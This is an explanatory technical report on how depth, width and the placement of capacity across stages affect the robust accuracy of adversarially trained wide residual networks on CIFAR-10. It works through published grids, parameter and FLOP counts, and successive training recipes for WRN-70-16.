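# Depth, width and the placing of capacity in adversarially trained residual networks

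## Residual networks, adversarial training and how capacity is counted

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input and produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, for each filter. Such a network can label ordinary pictures well but mislabel pictures that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. Adversarial training, a standard defence, trains the network on such altered pictures. It works better in large networks than in very small ones, but large networks need more memory and computation. When these are limited, a designer has to choose between more layers (depth) and more channels per layer (width), and decide which part of the network gets them. Many of the experiments on this choice use residual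 networks, in which shortcut connections carry the signal around small groups of layers.

### Adversarial perturbations and the min-max problem

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of a successful attack. If a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly, a second image $z$ is adversarial when it is a valid image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the classifier gives it a different label. The difference between the two images is the adversarial perturbation. Most work on depth and width measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so an attacker may change every pixel value, but each by at most $\epsilon$.

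The limit on how much an attacker may change an image depends on the data set. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. The usual limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution, and the usual limit is 4/255. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, depends on the limit as well as on the network, so figures for the two data sets are not comparable.

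Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it still has:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label of image $x$, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss under that attack.

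Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back to the limit, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven such steps of size 2/255, and ten steps later became common. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten-step adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, which is one reason network size matters so much here.

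The same 2017 paper contains early evidence that robustness takes capacity. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network, with layers of 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling it. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, and the wider network had a lower adversarial loss. They proposed that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the data points, rather than just the points themselves. Both experiments enlarged the network by widening it, so they showed that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, but not whether extra depth would have worked as well.

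### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The twenty-step version, PGD-20, is quick to run, so it suits studies that test hundreds of architectures.

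PGD can also overstate robustness, which Croce and Hein attribute to two causes. The first is its fixed step size, which leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre perturbation if chosen poorly. The second is the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. In one of their examples, dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made PGD work again and lowered the apparent robustness.

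Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images, without gradients. A test image counts as robust if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the common standard for comparing models. It determines the rankings on RobustBench, the leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized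 benchmark of adversarial robustness.

The gap between accuracy under PGD-20 and accuracy under a stronger suite of attacks varies, which is the main difficulty in comparing networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case, in which one network scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under the stronger suite. Many of the architectural gains in this literature are between one and three percentage points. A ranking based on PGD-20 alone is therefore provisional, at least where the networks differ in more than their shape.

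### The training recipe

The training recipe is everything in training except the architecture, such as the loss, the schedule, the data and the stopping rule. A few parts of the recipe come up in nearly every experiment on depth and width.

TRADES is an alternative loss, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. A toy example shows how the parts can conflict. Cut a line into strips of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but a perturbation can flip every one of its answers. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time and cannot be attacked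 any further. The loss has a term for each part:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

CE, the cross-entropy, rewards correct answers on clean images. KL, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, penalizes predictions that change under attack. The designer balances the two terms by choosing $\beta$. The tension has eased since 2019. *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust models are closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100.

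Adversarial training can also go on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, while the loss on the training images kept decreasing. This decline is called robust overfitting, and it also occurred on ImageNet at 4/255, where robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness that can occur when training uses one-step attacks.

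The simple remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. Papers differ in how they select and report checkpoints, and this affects their results. Rice and colleagues chose their best checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which slightly inflates the result, whereas Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 separate validation images. Some papers report the last checkpoint, some the best, and a few both.

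Weight averaging makes the exact stopping point of training matter less. Each training step updates a running average of the weights, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$ with $\tau$ slightly below 1, and the evaluation uses $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, this raised robust accuracy by 1.41 percentage points without changing the architecture, and the accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 passes through the data.

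### Blocks, stages and the WRN notation

Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep network often made it worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper one had the higher error, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its error on the training images was also higher, so overfitting was not the explanation. The paper's solution was the residual block, a small group of convolutions with a shortcut around it. If the convolutions compute $F(x)$, the block outputs $F(x) + x$, so a block whose convolutions don't help can simply pass its input along. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error, 25.03% against 27.88% for 18 layers.

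Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) then argued in *Wide Residual Networks* that residual networks had become too thin and too deep, and introduced the design that most CIFAR-10 robustness work uses. A wide residual network, or WRN, has an initial convolution followed by three stages of blocks. The stages work at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8, and have 16, 32 and 64 base channels, multiplied by a width factor $k$. In the name WRN-$d$-$k$, $d$ is the number of layers. Each block contains two 3×3 convolutions, and $d$ includes four other layers, so each stage has $(d-4)/6$ blocks. WRN-34-10 thus has five blocks per stage, with 160, 320 and 640 channels. WRN-70-16, the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained, has eleven blocks per stage.

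ResNet-50, a common choice for ImageNet, has a different layout, with four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks on grids that shrink from 56×56 to 7×7. Each block is a "bottleneck", in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution works on the reduced set, and another 1×1 convolution expands it again. Advice about the third stage of a WRN concerns its last stage, just before the output, whereas the third stage of a ResNet-50 has the most blocks and is followed by another stage.

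### Parameters and FLOPs by stage

The calculations in this part are this report's own, based on the published layouts. A 3×3 convolution with $C$ input channels and $C$ output channels has $9C^2$ weights. The network applies them at every position, so the layer performs $9C^2$ multiplications per position, each with an addition. FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed to process one image, have no universal definition (*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, 2022). The FLOP figures below follow He and colleagues in counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counting them separately would double these figures.

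The number of channels doubles from one stage of a WRN to the next, so the weights per layer quadruple. With a uniform width factor, the three stages hold weights in the ratio 1:4:16, which puts about 76% of them in the last stage. The number of grid positions falls by a factor of four each time, from 1,024 to 256 to 64. This cancels the growth in weights, so all three stages use nearly the same number of FLOPs. He et al. adopted the doubling rule to keep the computing time per layer constant.

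A WRN has about $16{,}128\,(d-4)\,k^2$ weights across its stages. The formula overestimates by a few per cent because the first convolution of each stage has fewer input channels than output channels. Parameters and FLOPs both grow linearly with depth and quadratically with width, so halving the width factor allows four times as many blocks at the same size. For example, a WRN-100-5, with sixteen blocks per stage, would be about the same size as WRN-28-10, with four.

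The table shows the effect of giving the stages different width factors. It lists the layout of WRN-34-10, followed by that of the same network with the last stage's width factor cut from 10 to 4.

| Part of WRN-34-10 | Grid | Channels | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 2.1 | 2.15 |
| Stage 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 8.8 | 2.25 |
| Stage 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 35.2 | 2.25 |
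| Whole network | | | 46.1 | 6.66 |
| Stage 3 at width factor 4 | 8×8 | 256 | 6.1 | 0.39 |
| Whole network with that stage | | | 17.0 | 4.80 |

The cut removes 63% of the parameters but only 28% of the FLOPs. The remaining total agrees with the 17.05 million parameters that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) list for this "10-10-4" network in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They found it more robust than the full-width original. Adding a block to either stage 1 or stage 3 adds about 0.47 billion FLOPs, but the block adds about 0.5 million parameters in stage 1 and 7.4 million in stage 3.

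ResNet-50 is less extreme because its last stage is short and its blocks are bottlenecks. That stage holds about 64% of the weights in the four stages and uses about 19% of the network's 3.8 billion FLOPs.

### Three meanings of equal size

Two networks of "equal size" may have the same number of parameters, the same FLOPs or the same training time, and a match on one measure does not guarantee a match on the others. Parameters and FLOPs rise together as long as every stage has the same width factor and number of blocks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists 36.5 million parameters and 5.20 billion FLOPs for WRN-28-10, and 267 million and 38.8 billion for WRN-70-16, or about seven million parameters per billion FLOPs in both cases.

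Uneven stage widths break the link between parameter count and FLOPs. The same paper lists WRN-34-12 at 66.5 million parameters and 9.6 billion FLOPs. A 34-layer network with width factors of 20, 20 and 8 has almost the same number of parameters, 68.1 million, but needs about twice the computation, 19.1 billion FLOPs. The uniform network closest to it in FLOPs is WRN-46-14, at 18.6 billion, which has 128 million parameters. The uneven network can therefore look inefficient when networks are matched by parameters and efficient when they are matched by FLOPs. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) documents the same problem in language and vision models, where changing the measure of efficiency can reverse a ranking, and warns that authors may unknowingly mislead readers by reporting only the measure that favours their model.

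Training time is harder to predict from a layout. FLOPs leave out memory access, communication between chips and how much of the hardware is busy. A graphics processor handles a few large operations more efficiently than a long sequence of small ones, and layers have to run one after another, so deeper networks tend to take longer to train than their FLOPs suggest. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that WRN-40-4, with 8.9 million parameters, trained eight times as fast as a thin residual network with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million parameters. At more moderate depths the effect can be small or reversed. On the 32 processor cores that Gowal and colleagues used, WRN-28-10 reached its peak robust accuracy after an hour and a quarter and WRN-70-16 after four hours, about three times as long for more than seven times the FLOPs. Time may have grown less than FLOPs partly because the two networks peaked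 at different points in the training schedule, but idle hardware in the smaller run is also a likely cause.

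## The 2020 depth and width grid on CIFAR-10

Early attempts to enlarge adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks mostly changed one dimension at a time. Mądry and colleagues widened theirs, and Rice and colleagues also found gains from extra width. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tried depth. After they added 200,000 unlabelled web images to the training set, their networks began to underfit, with low robust accuracy even on the training images. To add capacity, they kept the width factor at 8 and increased the depth from 34 layers to 70 and then 106. Robust accuracy rose from 53.35% to 55.04% and then 56.30% under MultiTargeted, an attack that pushes each image towards every wrong class in turn. Under a weaker 20-step gradient attack, going from 34 to 106 layers gained half as much, 1.47 points.

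WRN-106-8 has about 104 million parameters, roughly the same as WRN-34-15. Uesato and colleagues did not train a wide network of that size, so their trial showed that depth can help, but not that it helps more than width.

### Twelve networks under one recipe

Gowal and colleagues noted that nobody had yet varied both depth and width in a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10. They combined four depths (28, 34, 40 and 46 layers) with three width factors (10, 15 and 20), which gave twelve networks. They trained each network once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web search. The extra images had no reliable labels, so an ordinary, non-robust classifier labelled them.

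The networks were trained with ordinary adversarial training using ten-step PGD, without TRADES or weight averaging. On CIFAR-10 alone, training ran for 200 passes through the data in batches of 128. With the extra images, it ran for the equivalent of 400 passes, and each batch held 512 CIFAR-10 images and 512 extra ones. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through training and again three-quarters of the way through. These settings were the defaults for WRN-28-10, the baseline in most of the paper's other experiments, and were also used for the larger networks.

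For each setting, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and stopped each at its best robust accuracy on the 1,024 validation images. They kept the one that did better on those images and attacked it on all 10,000 test images with two self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack, followed by MultiTargeted. This combination is about as strong as AutoAttack. For a network released by Rice and colleagues, it gave a robust accuracy of 53.38%, compared with 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard. The grid therefore avoids the main weakness of rankings based on PGD-20.

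The table gives the robust accuracies. The parameter counts and FLOPs follow from the layout of each network.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only (%) | Robust accuracy, with extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 5.2 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| WRN-28-15 | 82 | 11.8 | 51.79 | 59.81 |
| WRN-28-20 | 146 | 20.9 | 51.78 | 59.90 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 | 6.7 | 51.18 | 58.52 |
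| WRN-34-15 | 104 | 15.0 | 51.12 | 59.61 |
| WRN-34-20 | 185 | 26.6 | 52.91 | 60.90 |
| WRN-40-10 | 56 | 8.1 | 51.89 | 59.47 |
| WRN-40-15 | 126 | 18.1 | 52.18 | 60.44 |
| WRN-40-20 | 223 | 32.2 | 53.19 | 60.97 |
| WRN-46-10 | 66 | 9.5 | 52.02 | 59.40 |
| WRN-46-15 | 147 | 21.3 | 52.74 | 60.56 |
| WRN-46-20 | 262 | 37.9 | 53.24 | 61.14 |

The same arithmetic reproduces all eight parameter counts that *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) lists for its wide residual networks. Gowal and colleagues give 186 million parameters for WRN-34-20, about 1% more than the layout implies.

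Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times to measure how much results vary between runs. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with the extra images. The table uses these averages for WRN-28-10, while every other entry is the better of two runs, which slightly favours the larger networks. If the spread is a standard deviation, the better of two runs is about 0.13 points above the average, and less if it is chosen using a small validation set.

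Size clearly helps. WRN-46-20, the largest network, has the highest robust accuracy in both columns, 2.44 and 2.73 points above WRN-28-10. But accuracy falls in five of the 34 steps from one network to the next deeper or next wider one, counting both columns. Four of the falls are 0.20 points or less, which is within the noise. The fifth, on CIFAR-10 alone, is harder to dismiss. WRN-34-15 scored 0.67 points below WRN-28-15, although it has six more layers and 22 million more parameters.

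Two single runs of WRN-28-10 would typically differ by about a third of a point, so a fall of 0.67 is about twice the expected noise. Both runs of WRN-34-15 may have gone badly, or larger networks may vary more than the baseline. Gowal and colleagues measured the spread only for WRN-28-10, so the grid doesn't show which. Either way, a half-point difference between two individual networks in this table is weak evidence.

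### WRN-46-15 against WRN-28-20

Gowal and colleagues concluded from the grid that "for identical parameter count, deeper models can perform better", and gave the example of WRN-46-15 against WRN-28-20. The deeper network scored 0.96 points higher on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points higher with the extra images, net differences of 96 and 66 test images.

WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 allow an unusually fair comparison of shapes because they are close in size whether measured by parameters, FLOPs or training time. WRN-46-15 has about 147 million parameters and WRN-28-20 about 146 million, their FLOPs differ by about 2%, and both took roughly five hours to train on the same hardware. Their clean accuracy is also almost the same: 86.73% for the deeper network and 86.87% for the wider one without extra data, and 91.78% and 91.63% with it. The deeper network's advantage is therefore that more of its correct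 predictions stay correct under attack, rather than that it classifies more clean images correctly.

The first gap is about three times the typical difference between two runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The second gap is about twice the typical difference, no larger than the unexplained fall at WRN-34-15. It adds some support because it is in the same direction and comes from separately trained networks, but the support is limited because both comparisons use the same two shapes and the same test images.

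A second pair in the grid supports the same conclusion. WRN-40-15 has 14% fewer parameters than WRN-28-20, yet it scored 0.40 points higher without extra data and 0.54 points higher with it. The comparison between WRN-46-10 and WRN-28-15 is less clear. WRN-46-10, the deeper network, is 20% smaller and scored 0.23 points higher without extra data, but 0.41 points lower with it.

Both of the favourable comparisons involve WRN-28-20, the most extreme shape in the grid. Widening the 28-layer network from a factor of 15 to 20 added 64 million parameters but changed robust accuracy by only −0.01 points without extra data and +0.09 with it. At 34 layers, the same widening added 1.79 and 1.29 points. Twenty-eight layers may be too few to make use of a width factor of 20. If so, the comparisons show that a network can be too shallow for its width, not that designers should generally prefer depth.

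One matched pair can show that shape matters at a fixed size, at least under this recipe and at about 146 million parameters. Two points are too few to locate the best ratio of depth to width, and they don't show whether the advantage continues at 70 or 100 layers or holds for much smaller networks. Each of the twelve networks also has the same number of blocks and the same width factor in every stage. When Huang and colleagues varied the stages separately in their 2022 study, they found no substantial correlation between total depth or width and robustness.

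### Gains per added parameter

The other ten networks allow a broader comparison. One way is to increase only the depth or only the width of WRN-28-10 and divide the gain in robust accuracy by the number of parameters added.

| Change from WRN-28-10 | Parameters added (millions) | Gain per 10 million, CIFAR-10 only (points) | Gain per 10 million, with extra images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth to 34 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
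| Depth to 40 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Depth to 46 | 29 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Width to 15 | 46 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Width to 20 | 109 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, every increase in depth gained more per parameter than either increase in width. With the extra images, the result depended on the final depth. Per parameter, going to 34 layers gained less than going to a width factor of 15, going to 40 layers gained much more, and going to 46 layers gained slightly more (0.34 against 0.31).

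These rates also favour depth simply because the depth steps are smaller, and the first few million extra parameters usually help more than later ones. A fairer comparison adds the same number of parameters in each direction. A 28-layer network would need a width factor of about 13.4 to have as many parameters as WRN-46-10. Interpolating between the measured 28-layer networks, on a logarithmic scale of size, gives this network an estimated robust accuracy of about 51.5% without extra data and 59.4% with it. WRN-46-10 scored 52.02% and 59.40%, so depth is about half a point ahead without extra data and level when extra data is used.

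It is also possible to use the whole grid, which reduces the influence of any single run. Averaged over the three width factors, going from 28 to 46 layers raised robust accuracy by 1.21 points without extra data and 0.99 with it, while multiplying the parameters by 1.8. Averaged over the four depths, going from a width factor of 10 to 20 raised it by 1.31 and 1.78 points, but multiplied the parameters by four. Per doubling of the parameter count, this works out as follows:

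| Direction | CIFAR-10 only (points per doubling) | With extra images (points per doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, 28 to 46 layers | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Width factor, 10 to 20 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

If run-to-run noise is as large as it was on WRN-28-10, the difference between adding depth and adding width is uncertain by about a quarter of a point. Depth leads by about three times that amount without extra data, but only by about that amount with it. The grid therefore supports choosing depth when training on CIFAR-10 alone, but only weakly suggests it when the extra images outnumber the CIFAR-10 images ten to one.

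Even without extra data, the preference for depth weakens in the widest networks. At a width factor of 20, going from 34 to 46 layers added 77 million parameters but raised the score by only 0.33 points, or 0.24 with the extra images. WRN-34-20 has 25% more parameters than WRN-46-15, the winner of the matched pair, and scored 0.17 and 0.34 points higher, which is roughly the gain expected from the extra parameters at the rates above. The grid therefore gives little reason to think that a width factor of 20 is too wide for a network with at least 34 layers.

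### What a fixed recipe may hide

Holding the recipe constant makes the grid a controlled experiment, but it also creates a problem of interpretation, because networks of different shapes may need different training settings. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, demonstrated this for width. They split the adversarial training loss into the loss on the clean image and the extra loss that the attack causes, and multiplied the second part by a weight $\lambda$:

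$$L(x) + \lambda \,\big[L(x+\delta) - L(x)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the clean terms cancel, leaving ordinary adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes the attack's damage more heavily.

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks with width factors of 5 and 10, three times for each setting, and tested them with PGD-20. The narrower network was more accurate with $\lambda = 1$ (50.87% to 50.12%), but the wider one was more accurate with $\lambda = 2$ (55.78% to 54.10%). Testing only $\lambda = 1$ would have suggested that the extra width did not help.

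Their explanation separates whether a label is correct from whether it is stable under attack, much as TRADES does. Extra width can improve accuracy on clean images while making labels less stable. In their TRADES runs at the usual penalty weight, doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 84.44% to 84.90% but lowered the share of images with a stable label from 68.27% to 67.25%, so robust accuracy fell slightly. A stronger penalty restored some of the stability, and the wider network then had higher robust accuracy than the narrower one. The best penalty weight was 12 at a width factor of 5 and 18 at a width factor of 10.

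Gowal and colleagues trained every network in their grid with the equivalent of $\lambda = 1$. The grid may therefore understate what the wide networks could do, and WRN-28-20 in particular might have closed the gap under a stronger penalty. It is less clear whether WRN-46-15 would have gained as much. Wu and colleagues also derived a bound on how sharply the loss can change with the input. This bound grows with the square root of width times depth, so it gives no reason to think that only wide networks need a stronger penalty. But it applies to simple fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and Wu and colleagues varied only width in their experiments. Resolving the question would require tuning $\lambda$ separately for each network in the matched pair.

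### The origin of WRN-70-16

After testing each ingredient separately, Gowal and colleagues combined the ones that had helped. They replaced ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, added weight averaging, and replaced the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with SiLU, a smooth alternative. They also chose a new architecture, WRN-70-16.

This network lies outside the grid, with 24 more layers than the deepest network tested and a width factor between two of the tested values. It follows the two lessons Gowal and colleagues drew from the grid, that larger networks are more robust and that deeper ones can be better at equal size. But they reported no experiment that singles out 70 layers or a width factor of 16, so the choice was an extrapolation.

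Under AutoAttack, WRN-70-16 reached a robust accuracy of 57.20% on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with the extra images, up from previous bests of 53.74% and 59.53%. Most of the improvement without extra data came from training rather than architecture. Against the same suite of attacks, WRN-34-20 scored 52.91% in the grid and 56.82% under the final recipe, a rise of 3.91 points with no change in its layout. Moving to WRN-70-16 under the final recipe added another 0.32 points.

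Under AutoAttack, WRN-70-16 reaches 57.20% robust accuracy and the smaller network reaches 56.86%, a net difference of 34 test images. WRN-70-16 uses about 45% more parameters and FLOPs, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower, at 85.29% against 85.64%. The gap in robust accuracy is about what two runs of a single architecture would produce, so the comparison doesn't show that WRN-70-16 is the more robust design. Even a larger gap would not have isolated the effect of depth, because the deeper network is also much larger.

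WRN-46-20 is the natural network to compare with WRN-70-16, since it is only about 2% smaller in both parameters and FLOPs. Gowal and colleagues did not report WRN-46-20 under the final recipe, which would have directly tested whether the advantage of depth extends beyond 46 layers. In the grid, WRN-46-20 led WRN-34-20 by 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 alone, almost exactly the lead that WRN-70-16 later had over the same network. Leads measured under different recipes are only loosely comparable, but these provide no evidence that 70 layers with a width factor of 16 are better than 46 layers with a width factor of 20.

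The results with extra images don't fill the gap, because the only smaller network that Gowal and colleagues reported with them under the final recipe was WRN-28-10, at 62.80%. WRN-70-16 beat it by 3.08 points with more than seven times the parameters. In the grid, WRN-46-20 had almost the same size advantage over WRN-28-10 and beat it by 2.73 points, so size could account for most of WRN-70-16's lead.

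Later work also shows that WRN-70-16's lead over WRN-34-20 depends on training. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) retrained both networks for more epochs. WRN-70-16 then led by 1.48 points, or by 0.82 points when they also used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. WRN-70-16 still became a standard architecture for record attempts on CIFAR-10. It kept that role until Bartoldson and colleagues beat the best WRN-70-16 result of the time by about a point with WRN-82-8. This network is deeper and narrower, with 79 million parameters, and they trained it on more data for the same total computation.

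## WideResNet-70-16 under successive training recipes

WRN-70-16 set several CIFAR-10 records for robust accuracy between 2020 and 2023. Its layout stayed the same while the training changed, so the results show how much training alone can change robust accuracy. Most of the papers also trained WRN-28-10, which has about a seventh of the parameters, and comparing the two networks shows how much the extra size helps.

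Gowal and colleagues, who chose the architecture by extrapolating from their grid, set the first of these records in 2020, with and without 500,000 extra web images. Those images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators later withdrew because some of its content was offensive. Rebuffi and colleagues instead generated a million new images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the classifier received no outside data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) raised the number of generated images to 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model with more realistic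 output.

The table lists results under AutoAttack at 8/255. An epoch here means 50,000 training images, whatever their source. The first row, from the 2022 study by Huang, Lu and colleagues, is only a baseline for a plain TRADES recipe, so the table gives no WRN-28-10 figure for it. The other rows include a WRN-28-10 figure where the same paper trained that network on the same data for the same number of epochs.

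| Recipe | Added images | Epochs | WRN-70-16 (%) | WRN-28-10 (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lu and colleagues, plain TRADES | None | 100 | 52.80 | | |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 200 | 57.20 | | |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 from the web | 400 | 65.88 | 62.80 | 3.08 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | None | 400 | 60.07 | 57.61 | 2.46 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 500,000 from the web | 800 | 66.58 | 62.06 | 4.52 |
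| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 1 million generated | 800 | 64.25 | 60.75 | 3.50 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 2,000 | 66.11 | 63.44 | 2.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million generated | 400 | 65.54 | 63.35 | 2.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 million generated | 800 | 67.92 | | |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 2,000 | 70.69 | | |

The 62.06% figure comes from the combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. The two evaluations agreed to within 0.11 points on every CIFAR-10 network that Rebuffi and colleagues tested both ways. The epoch counts are less certain because the two 2021 papers give identical results for a million generated images without CutMix, but one describes 400 epochs of training and the other 800.

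### Gains from training and gains from size

WRN-70-16 gained 17.89 points of robust accuracy between the first and last rows, with no change in depth or width. Added images account for much of this gain, but robust accuracy also rose by 7.27 points among the rows without them. The first 4.40 of those points separate two TRADES recipes, one of which ran for twice as long and included weight averaging and the SiLU activation. That difference exceeds WRN-70-16's lead over WRN-28-10 in all but one of the matched pairs.

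A small network trained with a later recipe often beats a large one trained with an earlier recipe. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images and reached 67.31%, above every earlier WRN-70-16 result in the table. An 18-layer residual network that Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million generated images reached 58.50%, ahead of the WRN-70-16 that had set the 2020 record without added data. Data selection also made a difference in the 2020 experiments, where WRN-70-16 scored 0.81 points higher with a new selection of web images than with an earlier group's selection from the same collection.

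In the matched pairs, a sevenfold increase in parameters adds between 2.2 and 4.5 points, or roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points per doubling. This is close to the range in the 2020 grid. Because WRN-70-16 is both deeper and wider than WRN-28-10, the pairs measure the effect of size but don't show how to divide capacity between depth and width.

How much a larger network helps also depends on the training recipe. With the web images and ordinary cropping, Rebuffi and colleagues found that WRN-70-16 beat the smaller network by 2.83 points, 65.88% to 63.05%. Adding CutMix raised the large network to 66.56% but lowered the small one to 62.06%, which widened the gap to 4.50 points. They suggest that the small network lacked the capacity to use so much varied data.

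Gowal and colleagues found a larger effect of the same kind in an artificial experiment that treated images from one generator, BigGAN, as real data. They tested networks on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. The training set was 99% blurry pictures, drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class, and 1% BigGAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16 beat the 18-layer network by 17.37 points. When all the training images came from BigGAN, the difference between the networks shrank, and all of them came close to full robustness. Extra capacity therefore seems most valuable when good examples make up a small share of the training data.

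The small lead under Wang and colleagues' recipe fits this pattern. WRN-70-16 led by 2.89 points with a million images from the older diffusion model and no CutMix, and by 2.19 points with a million from the newer one. But the batch size also differed, and a change of 0.7 points between two pairs of networks is not much larger than the noise.

### More layers at the same width

Rebuffi and colleagues provide one test of depth alone at this scale. Under the recipe with CutMix and a million generated images, they also trained WRN-106-16, which has the same width as WRN-70-16 but 36 more layers. Its robust accuracy was 64.64%, against 64.25% for WRN-70-16. The deeper network has about 56% more parameters, so the gain is about 0.6 points per doubling of parameters, half the rate of gain from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 under the same recipe.

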